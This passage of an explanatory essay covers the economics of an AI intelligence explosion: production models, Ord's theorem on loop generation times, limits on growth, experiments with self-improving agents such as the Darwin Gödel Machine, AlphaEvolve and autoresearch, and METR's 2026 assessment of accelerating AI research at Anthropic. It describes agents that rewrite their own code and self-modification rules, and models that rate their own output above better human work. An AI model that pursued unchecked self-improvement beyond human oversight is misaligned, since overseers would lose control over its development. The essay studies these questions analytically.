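F = (γ · K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) · L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The weight of computing power, γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1. The table shows how research effort changes as the number of researchers grows, with γ at one half and computing power fixed.

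| Number of researchers | Effort if σ = 0.5 | Effort if σ = 1 | Effort if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |

(The formula breaks down when σ is exactly 1, so the middle column uses its limiting form, K^γ · L^(1−γ).)

When σ is 0.5, even an infinite number of researchers could only double the research effort, so growth can accelerate without limit only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a fixed team of human researchers could then have set off an explosion by itself. When σ is above 1, λ must be greater than β, as in the Jones model. When σ is exactly 1, λ is multiplied by labour's weight, 1 − γ, so (1 − γ)λ must be greater than β.

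To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Some of the companies are young, so this gave 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They looked at how much computing power the companies bought per employee as it became cheaper relative to wages. A company that responds by buying much more per employee is treating computing power and employees as substitutes.

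Their baseline model gave a σ of 2.58, meaning that when wages rose by 1% relative to the price of computing power, companies used about 2.6% more computing power per employee. This would make a software explosion possible, provided λ is greater than β.

They then considered that researchers might need to test ideas at close to full size, because an idea that works on a small model may fail on a large one. Their frontier-experiments model therefore counts how many tests of this size a company can afford. Computing power got cheaper, but the largest models grew so quickly that each test became more expensive. This version gave a σ of −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

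The data are not good enough to show which of the two models is right. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research computing at each company, so they assumed that it was always one third of the computing power used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. In the frontier-experiments model, this means assuming that the number of possible experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong. Their headcounts also include staff who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites.

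The study is more useful for identifying what the disagreement is about. Eth and Davidson expect more efficient algorithms to reduce the computing power each experiment needs, which would let a laboratory run more experiments on the same chips. This helps if researchers can learn what they need from models of a fixed capability. But if they must always test on models that use a fixed fraction of the laboratory's chips, a more efficient algorithm improves the tests but doesn't increase their number. A laboratory could escape this limit if its AI systems became much better than human researchers at predicting large-scale results from small tests.

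### How long one turn of the loop takes

The equations so far treat improvement as continuous, as if each small gain immediately helped to produce the next. In practice, a company has to design, train and test a new system before it can use it. Ord shows that this changes when growth can reach infinity. He describes the loop with two lists of numbers, the gain in A from each turn and the generation time of each turn. His theorem is that A reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if:

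1. the generation times add up to a finite total, and
2. the gains add up to infinity.

If the generation times add up to infinity, the loop can complete only a finite number of turns by any given date, and each turn adds a finite amount, so A stays finite. If they add up to a finite total, the loop completes infinitely many turns within that time, and A passes every level as long as the gains add up without limit.

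Meeting one condition by a wide margin does not make up for failing the other. In one of Ord's examples, the nth turn takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A is 2 after one year, 8 after a year and a half, and 2,048 after a year and ten months. After two years and a month, it has 620 digits. But A never reaches infinity in a finite time, because 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … has no finite total. In another example, the nth turn takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is only slightly shorter, and adds just 1/n to A. Here A does reach infinity, after about a hundred years, though it stays tiny for almost all of that time.

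A mathematical singularity is therefore a poor test of whether growth is dangerous or even fast. A singularity also requires generation times to shrink towards zero, which Ord considers highly unlikely. Some loops take seconds, such as an AI agent rewriting the software tools around it, but those loops probably run out of improvements quickly if the model stays the same. Designing a better training process takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines would take decades. AI could shorten all of these times considerably, but each probably has a minimum.

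Growth can be faster than exponential without leading to a singularity. Suppose A grows by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second, 30% in the third and so on. After a year it is about 310 times its original level, compared with about three times if growth had stayed at 10% a month. If the pattern continues, the percentage growth rate rises without limit, but A is finite at every date. In the simple model with a power of A, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in finite time, but this can't happen if the loop has a minimum generation time.

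Ord thinks an intelligence explosion might go through several phases. At first, people set the pace and growth is exponential. As AI takes over the work, each round of improvement takes less time and growth accelerates. When the rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, and finally it levels off.

For example, suppose each turn doubles efficiency, the first turn takes a year, and each later turn is 10% shorter than the last. With no minimum length for a turn, efficiency would reach infinity after ten years. If no turn can take less than a month, the acceleration ends after a little more than nine years, by which time efficiency has grown nearly 17-million-fold. From then on, efficiency doubles every month, growing about 4,000-fold each year, until it runs into some other limit.

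The need to train each new system from scratch is one reason to expect each round of improvement to have a fairly long minimum time. Eth and Davidson count it as one of the two main obstacles to a software explosion, along with limited computing power for experiments. They note that better algorithms have historically made training more efficient, so a laboratory could use some of its gains to shorten training runs. It could not also use those gains to train a more capable model in the same time, so it would face a trade-off between faster rounds and larger improvements.

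Ord also warns that a short stretch of data can't show whether a loop will reach infinity. A feedback strength above 1 today is evidence for continued acceleration, but it could fall later as ideas run out, and a value below 1 could rise. He suggests that AI companies report their generation times, which are easier to measure than intelligence and directly show how much the loop is speeding up.

### Ceilings

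Walsh notes that the laws of physics limit any machine, for example through the speed of light and the uncertainty of quantum measurements. He suggests that intelligence may also have limits that come from its own complexity. He compares such limits to Dunbar's number, an estimate based on brain size that people can maintain only 100 to 250 stable relationships. He sees no reason to think human intelligence is near such a limit, but little reason to think the limit must be far above it.

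The known physical limits are too distant to prevent machines from greatly surpassing people. According to Sandberg, a system one metre across and weighing one kilogram can store at most about 10^43 bits. A modern hard disk of roughly that weight stores about 10^14. Sandberg also notes that even a civilization spreading at the speed of light could not grow exponentially forever, because the volume it can reach grows only with the cube of time.

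Nearer limits matter more. Thorstad points out that transistors in the best chips are already only about ten times as wide as an atom, and that packing them more densely makes chips harder to cool. Ord adds that the best possible silicon chip could be far worse than the best computer that physics allows, and that the best possible neural network could be far worse than some other kind of program. Training data may also lack information that people have never written down. An intelligence explosion could therefore stop well short of perfect intelligence, and explosions that started from different designs could stop at different levels.

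Benthall argues that a system that only rewrites its own code will soon stop getting better at prediction. An ideal predictor starts with a prior, its beliefs before seeing any evidence, and updates them as data come in. A system can make these calculations more accurate until they are perfect, and faster until it reaches the limit of its hardware. But it cannot intelligently choose a better prior without evidence, and it has to interact with the world to get more evidence.

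This is a good argument against a machine that becomes all-knowing by thinking in isolation, but the existence of a limit doesn't mean that AI systems will reach it soon. Present-day systems are far from perfect calculation and could improve enormously before reaching it. AI laboratories also run experiments all the time, which gives their systems new evidence about which training methods work.

Walsh's last objection comes from the theory of computation. For some problems, the work grows so quickly with the size of the problem that even exponential growth in computing power helps little. Suppose a computer has just enough time to check every possible round trip through 20 cities. In the same time, a computer a million times as fast could check every round trip through only 24. Other problems are undecidable, meaning no program can solve every case, however fast it runs.

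Yampolskiy replies that a machine does not have to solve undecidable problems to be superintelligent, since people can't solve them either. He is less convincing when he suggests that new kinds of computer, such as quantum computers, could avoid these limits, because quantum computers cannot solve undecidable problems.

In practice, researchers rarely need to check every possibility. In 2006, mathematicians used the structure of the problem to find a route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and prove that it was the shortest. Walsh accepts that much of AI works by such shortcuts, but notes that for some problems even good approximations are out of reach. If designing better AI were a problem of this kind, complexity would slow an intelligence explosion. So far, engineers have kept finding better designs without searching through all of them. In the Jones model, the growing difficulty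 of finding them would appear as a higher β.

The effect of a ceiling depends on how far away it is. A standard way to include one is to multiply the growth rate by (1 − A/M), where A is the current level and M is the maximum. If M is a million times the starting level, growth is 0.1% slower than it would be without a ceiling once A has grown a thousandfold, and 10% slower once A has grown 100,000-fold. Until then, someone watching the loop would see little sign of the ceiling.

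A low ceiling can prevent acceleration. In the example where λ exceeds β by 0.1, the percentage growth rate rises until A reaches one eleventh of the maximum, and then falls. If the maximum is less than 11 times the starting level, the percentage growth rate falls from the beginning. With stronger feedback, growth can accelerate under a lower ceiling. In Ord's version of Solomonoff's loop, where the difference is 1, the maximum only has to be more than twice the starting level. The training time needed to match GPT-2 has fallen 700-fold since 2019, which shows that the methods of that year had far more room for improvement than either example requires. Today's methods can be measured in the same way only after someone has improved on them.

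## Can a program that is good at tasks improve the way it learns?

A speech recognizer that gets better at transcribing speech does not get better at designing speech recognizers. Walsh bases his "meta-intelligence" argument on examples like this and considers it one of the strongest against a singularity. He thinks people who expect runaway growth confuse the intelligence to do a task with the ability to improve that intelligence. By 2016, deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) had greatly improved speech and image recognition, but those successes had not improved deep learning itself. People had made all the improvements to the algorithms through hard work. Walsh adds that people, too, find it much easier to learn to do one task better than to learn how to learn better.

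Walsh directs the argument at Chalmers's extension premise, that better systems will soon follow human-level AI. But that premise relies on people to improve the learning algorithm, so a speech recognizer's inability to improve itself doesn't count against it. Walsh also doubted that people would improve the algorithm soon, because progress in learning algorithms had not been fast or easy. That doubt now looks mistaken, given how much training methods have improved since 2019.

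His point about machines was correct for the systems of 2016, which could not improve AI. But language models write code, and learning algorithms are code, so skill at a task can overlap with the ability to improve AI. Several experiments have tested how much the two overlap.

The experiments changed different parts of an AI system. The weights are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. The scaffold is the ordinary program around the model, which gives it tools and instructions, and controls how many attempts it gets. The training method is the code and data that produce the weights. Walsh's argument is mainly about the training method.

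### An agent that rewrites its own scaffold

A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change would be an improvement. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced them with tests. Their system started with a single coding agent, which consisted of the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. Each round had four steps:

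1. The system picked an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. That agent examined the records of its own test results, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code.
3. The new agent attempted 10 programming tasks, then 50 more if it could do the basics, and 140 more if it was among the best so far.
4. If it could still edit code, it joined the archive, even if it had scored lower than its parent.

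After 80 rounds over about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, compared with 20% for the first agent. On a second test, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had built themselves more precise editing tools and started making several attempts at a task and choosing the best.

In a control experiment, the original agent made all the changes instead of its improved descendants. Scores rose at first, but the gains soon tapered off. The agents that had become better at coding were therefore also better at improving coding agents, which is the link Walsh found missing in 2016. But the experiment was a favourable case, because rewriting a coding agent is a coding task.

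The weights and the training method never changed. When the researchers put the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet into the best scaffold, the score rose to 59.5%. The loop could not have produced that gain, because it could not train a new model. The newer model scored only 19% in the original scaffold, so the better scaffold was necessary too. Zhang and colleagues describe a continuous rise over the 80 rounds, not an acceleration, and leave open whether a longer run would have kept improving.

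People had also fixed the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive, but some successors relax or change such rules. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a measure based on an agent's whole line of descendants. This makes sense if Walsh is right that doing a task well and improving well are different abilities. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a system called Hyperagents can edit the procedure it uses to modify itself.

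### Models that train on their own answers

A model can change its own weights by answering questions, judging its answers and training on the ones it approves. This works only if the model is better at recognizing right answers than at producing them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured this advantage as:

gap = accuracy of the approved answers − accuracy of all the answers.

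Suppose a model gets 40% of its answers right, and approves 80% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it approves 32 right ones and 18 wrong ones. The approved answers are 64% accurate, so the gap between their accuracy and that of all the answers is 24 percentage points. If the model approved right and wrong answers equally often, the gap would be zero and the model would gain nothing from training on the approved answers.

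The researchers had models from several families write 128 answers to each question and then grade them. With nearly every grading method, the smallest models had no gap or a negative one. With some methods, the gap, measured as a share of the possible improvement, grew steadily with the amount of computation used to train the model. On small sudoku puzzles, only the largest models, with around 70 billion parameters, could improve. About 9% of one such model's answers were correct, compared with about 26% of the answers it approved. On trivia questions, every model's gap was below one percentage point, presumably because a model that doesn't know a fact can't recognize the correct answer either.

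This resembles a tipping point, since models below a certain size cannot start to improve themselves and larger ones can. But when Song and colleagues repeated the procedure on models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, the gap almost disappeared within two or three rounds, and the larger models did not keep improving any longer than the smaller ones. If there is a size above which models can sustain their improvement, these models had not reached it.

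The example above suggests why. After the first round, the wrong answers that remain are mostly ones the model has already approved. If it approves them again, the second round removes nothing. The researchers also found that the models' answers became less varied, so a large number of attempts was less likely to include a right one. They point out that no new information enters the process, so nobody should expect it to continue forever. The models are old, and stronger ones may have larger gaps, but this limit applies to them too. A proof checker or a software test avoids the limit by adding information that does not depend on the model's judgement.

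### AlphaEvolve and the training of Gemini

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which runs on Gemini models, improved code used to train Gemini models. A person supplies a program to improve and another program that scores candidates (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). AlphaEvolve prompts Gemini to change an earlier version of the program, and includes other attempts and their scores in the prompt. It then runs the changed program, stores it with its score and repeats the process.

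One of the programs AlphaEvolve worked on helps multiply large grids of numbers, a basic operation in training Gemini. The computer splits each multiplication into blocks, and the best block size depends on the shape of the grids and the details of the chip. AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule for choosing the blocks. A bad rule could slow the multiplication but not make its result wrong. The engineers timed the candidate rules on real chips. They used half of a collection of grid shapes for the search and the other half to check that the winning rule worked on shapes it had not been tuned for.

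The new rule made this operation 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The operation therefore took up only about 5% of the training time, so even eliminating it would have saved no more than that. Halving the training time would take 69 improvements of 1% each. Novikov and colleagues call the gains moderate and say that feedback from one version to the next takes months.

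AlphaEvolve sped up the chips' calculations when training Gemini, but it did not change what Gemini learned from its data. Walsh could therefore say that the learning algorithm was no better. Faster training is enough, though, for a feedback loop based on efficiency. AlphaEvolve also finds better programs when it runs on a stronger model, which is the other half of the loop.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing the company's AI chips. In two days, the system had also found better rules for managing temporary storage, a job that used to take people months. The financial company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. That gain is far larger than Gemini's 1%, perhaps because Google's engineers had already found most of the easy savings. The announcement shows that AlphaEvolve is more widely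 used, but it gives no new figure for Gemini's training time, so it doesn't show whether later rounds of the loop brought larger gains.

### A loop of five-minute experiments

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, released autoresearch, a program that has an AI agent improve the training of a small language model. The agent edits a file of about 630 lines that contains the model's design and training procedure. It trains the model for five minutes, measures how well the model predicts text it hasn't seen, and keeps the edit if the result is better. It can repeat this all night without help. A person writes the instructions, and the agent may not change the data preparation or the test.

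Karpathy also ran the loop on nanochat, his larger project, whose leaderboard records how long it takes to train a model as good as GPT-2. According to Verdent, a company that makes AI coding tools, the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. Together they cut the training time by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Karpathy reports 11% improvement in nanochat's leaderboard time via autoresearch* (2026) reports that the agent found a missing scaling factor in the attention mechanism, the part of the model that relates words to one another. Apidog, another software company, reports that a second round brought the time down to 1.65 hours. This further gain was smaller, at 8%, though the second round may not have involved the same amount of work.

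Autoresearch is a better counterexample to Walsh than AlphaEvolve because the agent changed how a model learns, not just how fast the chips calculate. But people had made a larger improvement just before it started. RepoPilot, which summarizes software projects, lists the previous leaderboard entry as a switch to a different dataset. That change cut the time from 2.76 hours to 2.02, saving twice as much as both automated rounds combined. The agent could not have made this change in the published version of autoresearch, because it isn't allowed to alter the data.

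Fortune (2026) reported that some critics said Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, older software that automatically searches for good model designs and settings. AutoML mostly tries random or evolutionary variations, while Karpathy's agent can read research papers and form a hypothesis about what to try. Karpathy replied that some of the older methods were not nearly as powerful.

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR (2026) examined its 77 successive records, which cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes between May 2024 and March 2026. Four of them are credited to an AI agent and a person together. One agent noticed that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months, which every human contestant had missed. None of the four contained a deep new idea, but recent records set by humans alone were not very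 different, and four records are too few for a comparison.

Shallow ideas might be enough for a while. Training became 31 times faster overall, and shallow and moderate improvements together accounted for a factor of about 21. However, most of the gains came from ideas that contestants imported or adapted from research outside the contest, which made training about 20 times faster. The ideas they invented made it only 1.6 times faster. A self-improving system cut off from the rest of AI research would have had far fewer ideas to use.

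A better general model also helps with this kind of work. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which participants had eight working hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning, or further training, a model. Each participant was randomly assigned one of two Claude models to help. Those with the newer Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so the newer model made people about 1.8 times as fast at improving training code.

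### Why reliable checking matters

Most proposed changes don't help, so a loop needs a test that rejects nearly all of those that don't. In Karpathy's first round, only about 20 of 700 experiments produced improvements. A less reliable test that passed 90% of the real improvements and 5% of the other changes would have accepted 18 improvements and 34 useless or harmful changes, and later experiments would have built on both. If the test had wrongly passed only 0.5% of the other changes, it would have accepted about three of them.

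The speed of software is easy to check, so the same method works well on other programs. Software developer Simon Willison describes on his blog how Shopify's chief executive, Tobias Lütke, applied it to Liquid, the company's software for building web pages. After about 120 automated experiments, Liquid was 53% faster at its main job. Liquid's existing tests could catch changes that broke it.

The time a test takes also limits the speed of the loop. A five-minute test allows 12 experiments an hour on one machine. If the only reliable test is to train a large model for three months, each cluster can run four a year. Researchers can run small tests instead, and some ideas that succeed in them also work on large models. METR notes that Muon, a training algorithm from the NanoGPT contest, later helped to train much larger models, including Kimi K2.

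### Inventing a method and judging the result

A loop can also fail when a good test exists but nobody has the right idea. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether AI agents could invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper the models had never seen. The human method trains a model on feedback about its own earlier mistakes. The agents could run their own experiments and used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Their best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's improvement.

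This comes closest to testing what Walsh meant by improving the "fundamental machine learning algorithm". The result supports him for now, though it concerns only one invention and the figure was 15%, not zero. An agent that makes hundreds of small improvements to existing code may still be unable to find a new method.

Research also involves decisions that no program can score, such as which result matters. Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that no model met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick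 out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

These weaknesses help explain the design of the successful loops. AlphaEvolve and autoresearch make the model try again whether or not it judges its first attempt good enough, and a separate program chooses the best result. A model that rates its own work above better work cannot make that choice itself, just as a model with no gap in the self-training study cannot learn from its own grades.

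Scores on Epoch's tasks are nevertheless rising quickly. When a researcher there tried to automate his own job in February, AI failed at every task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the best models averaged 65% in October. A newer version of one of them reached 82% in November. Epoch studies AI rather than building it, and its tasks include graphic design, so the scores are only an indirect guide to how well AI would do the work of an AI laboratory.

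### What people still do

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, is sceptical of such experiments. He writes that nobody has observed sustained, open-ended self-improvement, and that every attempt has made modest gains over one or two cycles and then levelled off. In his view, people still define everything important in these loops: the set of possible solutions, the measure of success and the way the system generates changes. He considers the result closer to ordinary optimization than to what Good imagined.

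The self-training study fits this description well. The Darwin Gödel Machine fits it less well, because its best agents came from a long chain of modifications. People also no longer write the rules for generating changes. In AlphaEvolve and autoresearch, a language model selects what to change and can rewrite large parts of a program. But people still chose the measure of success in all four experiments and provided the computers.

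Humans are doing less of the work of instructing these programs, too. According to Garry's List, Karpathy said that AI had written 90% of the instruction file for autoresearch, the part the human was meant to write. But some of the remaining human work is slow, and a faster search would not shorten it. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions.

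An intelligence explosion depends on how much time the human work takes, not on whether people are formally in charge. A company could tell its AI systems once to make the next model cheaper to train, and the loop might then run for years towards that goal. El Louadi is right that this would not be a machine acting on its own initiative, but the growth could be just as fast. But if people have to design a new test for every improvement, they will limit the speed of the loop no matter how good the models become.

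### What is the "self" in self-improvement?

In the four experiments, the system that did the work was not always the one that improved.

| Experiment | What did the work | What improved | Did the improvement help the system that made it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | A coding agent | Its scaffold | Yes, in the next round |
| Self-training | A language model | Its weights | Yes, for two or three rounds |
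| AlphaEvolve | Gemini and its scaffold | The speed of training Gemini | Only through later models, after months |
| Autoresearch | An AI coding agent | The training method of a much weaker model | No |

Walsh defines the singularity in terms of a machine that redesigns itself, and only the first two experiments fit that description. They also have the clearest limits, because one could not change its model and the other had no new source of information. Good's argument requires only that a machine design a better machine, which can be a separate system, so a series of models that each help to train the next would be enough.

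AlphaEvolve is an early example of such a series, though a 1% saving is far too small to sustain it. Autoresearch would become another if its changes also worked on the large models that power its agents. The "self" that improves would then be the whole laboratory, including its models, chips, data and staff. A laboratory can improve its training method even if none of its models could do so alone.

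## Has AI research sped up as AI has taken over more of it?

If a laboratory is improving itself, its internal records should show its models getting better at a faster rate. METR examined such records at Anthropic in 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff there from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

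### What METR found at Anthropic

METR measured Anthropic's progress with AECI, the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

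The choice of method affects the result as much as the noise in the scores does. Other analyses gave results between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for this lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

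METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but it acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

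Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time, so investors as well as safety researchers had reason to care about the result. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, although AI companies give it free access to their models.

### A steeper trend or a single jump

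Anthropic had published its own estimate in April, along with Mythos Preview, a much stronger model than its predecessors. Estimates like this depend on where the analyst places the break between "before" and "after". Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* compares two such estimates. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With the break at the next model, Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28. The second estimate depends on a gain of about eight points in two months from a single new model.

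By October, METR could include later models, some of them unreleased. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that someone looking only at public models could still see one jump at Mythos and no other change in pace. The unreleased models make that explanation much harder to defend.

A mixture of the two is still possible. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos followed by a steeper trend. The later slope was 1.63 times the earlier one, or 1.69 times if Mythos took ten weeks to affect research. dprkay suspects that progress was about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and only recently reached twice the old rate.

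In November, METR discussed newly published data on how well OpenAI's models predict text during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Their prediction error had fallen several times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. This measure does not depend on which benchmarks researchers choose, but bigger training runs also reduce the error, so the data do not show that AI caused the faster decline.

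People can also speed up progress by inventing better methods. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well several growth curves predicted data they had not been fitted to. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which people developed. But reasoning models first appeared in late 2024, within METR's baseline period, so their invention does not easily explain a further doubling after October 2025.

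### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If that means 80% of the extra speed, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but less certain about the 80%. METR thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

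METR's reasons for the 80% were redacted. The researchers whose interviews it could publish gave differing explanations. According to dprkay, two of the eleven researchers quoted mentioned hiring, and one of them called it the biggest factor. Another researcher favoured an explanation that Anthropic redacted, revealing only that it was not AI.

The exact figure matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Ajeya Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic meets this threshold when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the doubling is plausibly due to AI. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks it already has.

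Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI was speeding up research, but not yet by a factor of 2. Brinsa reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that the private version was less certain, with a central estimate just below 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

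In May, METR (2026) criticized Anthropic's February risk report for neglecting how much AI could accelerate research before automating all of it. The report also relied on a small staff survey that METR considered weak evidence, and counted one missing answer as a "no".

### Lines of code and staff estimates

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff added eight times as much code per day to the company's software as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026) argues from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's output. If code and all other work contribute equally to research, eight times as much code with the same amount of other work multiplies output by the square root of 8, or about 2.8. But this assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, and others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

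People's own estimates of how much AI helps their work vary widely. In a survey of technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent thought AI had made their work three times as fast and 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question about value was asked. On one version of that question, respondents estimated a factor of 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and expected 2.5 for March 2027. METR thinks there are reasons to doubt the size of these figures.

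Anthropic's staff report larger gains. In April, engineers using Mythos Preview estimated that it sped them up by about a factor of four. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, taken literally, this would mean Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI if its technical employees could instead do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in every hour. Its author thought it very unlikely that AI was helping that much. By November, Cotra was citing informal staff estimates of about a factor of twelve.

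Self-reports like these can be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues mention a 2025 study by Becker and colleagues in which AI made programmers less productive. Cunningham's group considers the rising trend clearer than any single figure. They also cite more direct signs that AI's role is growing. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had increased 100-fold in six months. In a comparison of decisions about AI research, Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for Anthropic's 2025 models.

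### Discoveries outside the AI companies

If better models speed up research generally, public discoveries should also come faster. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) used data up to August 2026 to look for changes in pace around January. AI agents gathered the data, and METR warns that some mistakes probably remain.

Reports of security flaws in software rose most sharply.

| Software | Flaws reported in all of 2025 | Flaws reported in 2026 |
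|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 (by 24 June) |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (by 5 August) |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (by 4 August) |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (by 11 August) |

AI contributed to many of the cURL and OpenSSL discoveries, but only 1.3% of Microsoft's reports mention AI. The counts may also exaggerate how much the discoveries matter. The security company Vulncheck found that reported flaws rose 45% in the first half of 2026, while flaws that attackers were known to have used rose only 10%. Attackers may not have tried to use the new ones yet.

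METR also saw some acceleration in mathematics, although its evidence was weaker than Binder's later count of solved problems. It found no clear acceleration in any of seven series on algorithms, which are the closest public counterpart to what the self-improvement loop needs. The chess engine Stockfish has gained about 50 Elo points a year from better software since 2013, and its only change credited to a language model made it 0.6% faster. Gurobi, a program for solving optimization problems, gained 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% in its last four yearly releases. An AI system cut the record time for training a small image recognizer by about 23%, but people had made improvements of that size before.

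METR found this puzzling, since AI systems have set new records on individual optimization problems at little cost. One possible explanation is that people are spending far more on using AI to look for security flaws. Anthropic alone offered up to $100 million worth of Mythos credits for finding and fixing them, and other AI companies have similar programs. AI companies may also be keeping better training methods secret, which they have good reason to do. Anthropic limited how much the public version of its Fable 5 model would help people build leading AI models.

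The public series therefore do not refute METR's findings at Anthropic, but they show that access to capable models is not enough to make every kind of algorithm improve faster.

### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Doubling overall progress requires much more than doubling researchers' productivity. Cotra estimates, in four steps, that their productivity would have to increase about tenfold.

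1. Capability depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If only efficiency speeds up, it must more than double its pace to double the total. Suppose each used to contribute half of the progress. Compute still supplies its half, so efficiency must now supply one and a half times the old total, which is three times what it supplied before. If efficiency used to contribute two thirds, its pace must rise by a factor of 2.5.
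2. The size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain, so Cotra widens the range to between 2 and 3.
3. Research also needs computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power count equally, so research effort is the square root of their product. To raise effort by a factor of 2 to 3 through labour alone, labour must rise by a factor of 4 to 9.
4. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas faster. The gain in labour must therefore keep growing just to hold the new pace, and after several months it might need to be about ten.

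Cotra compares a tenfold speedup to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes outside, which is different from turning each researcher into a team of ten.

The result is sensitive to the assumptions. The following table shows the first and third steps with different numbers, assuming that efficiency used to contribute half of all progress.

| Overall progress due to AI | Pace of efficiency gains | Labour gain if labour's weight is 0.3 | Labour gain if labour's weight is 0.5 | Labour gain if labour's weight is 0.7 |
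|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times as fast | 1.8 times | 7 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 1.7 times as fast | 2.4 times | 19 | 5.8 | 3.5 |
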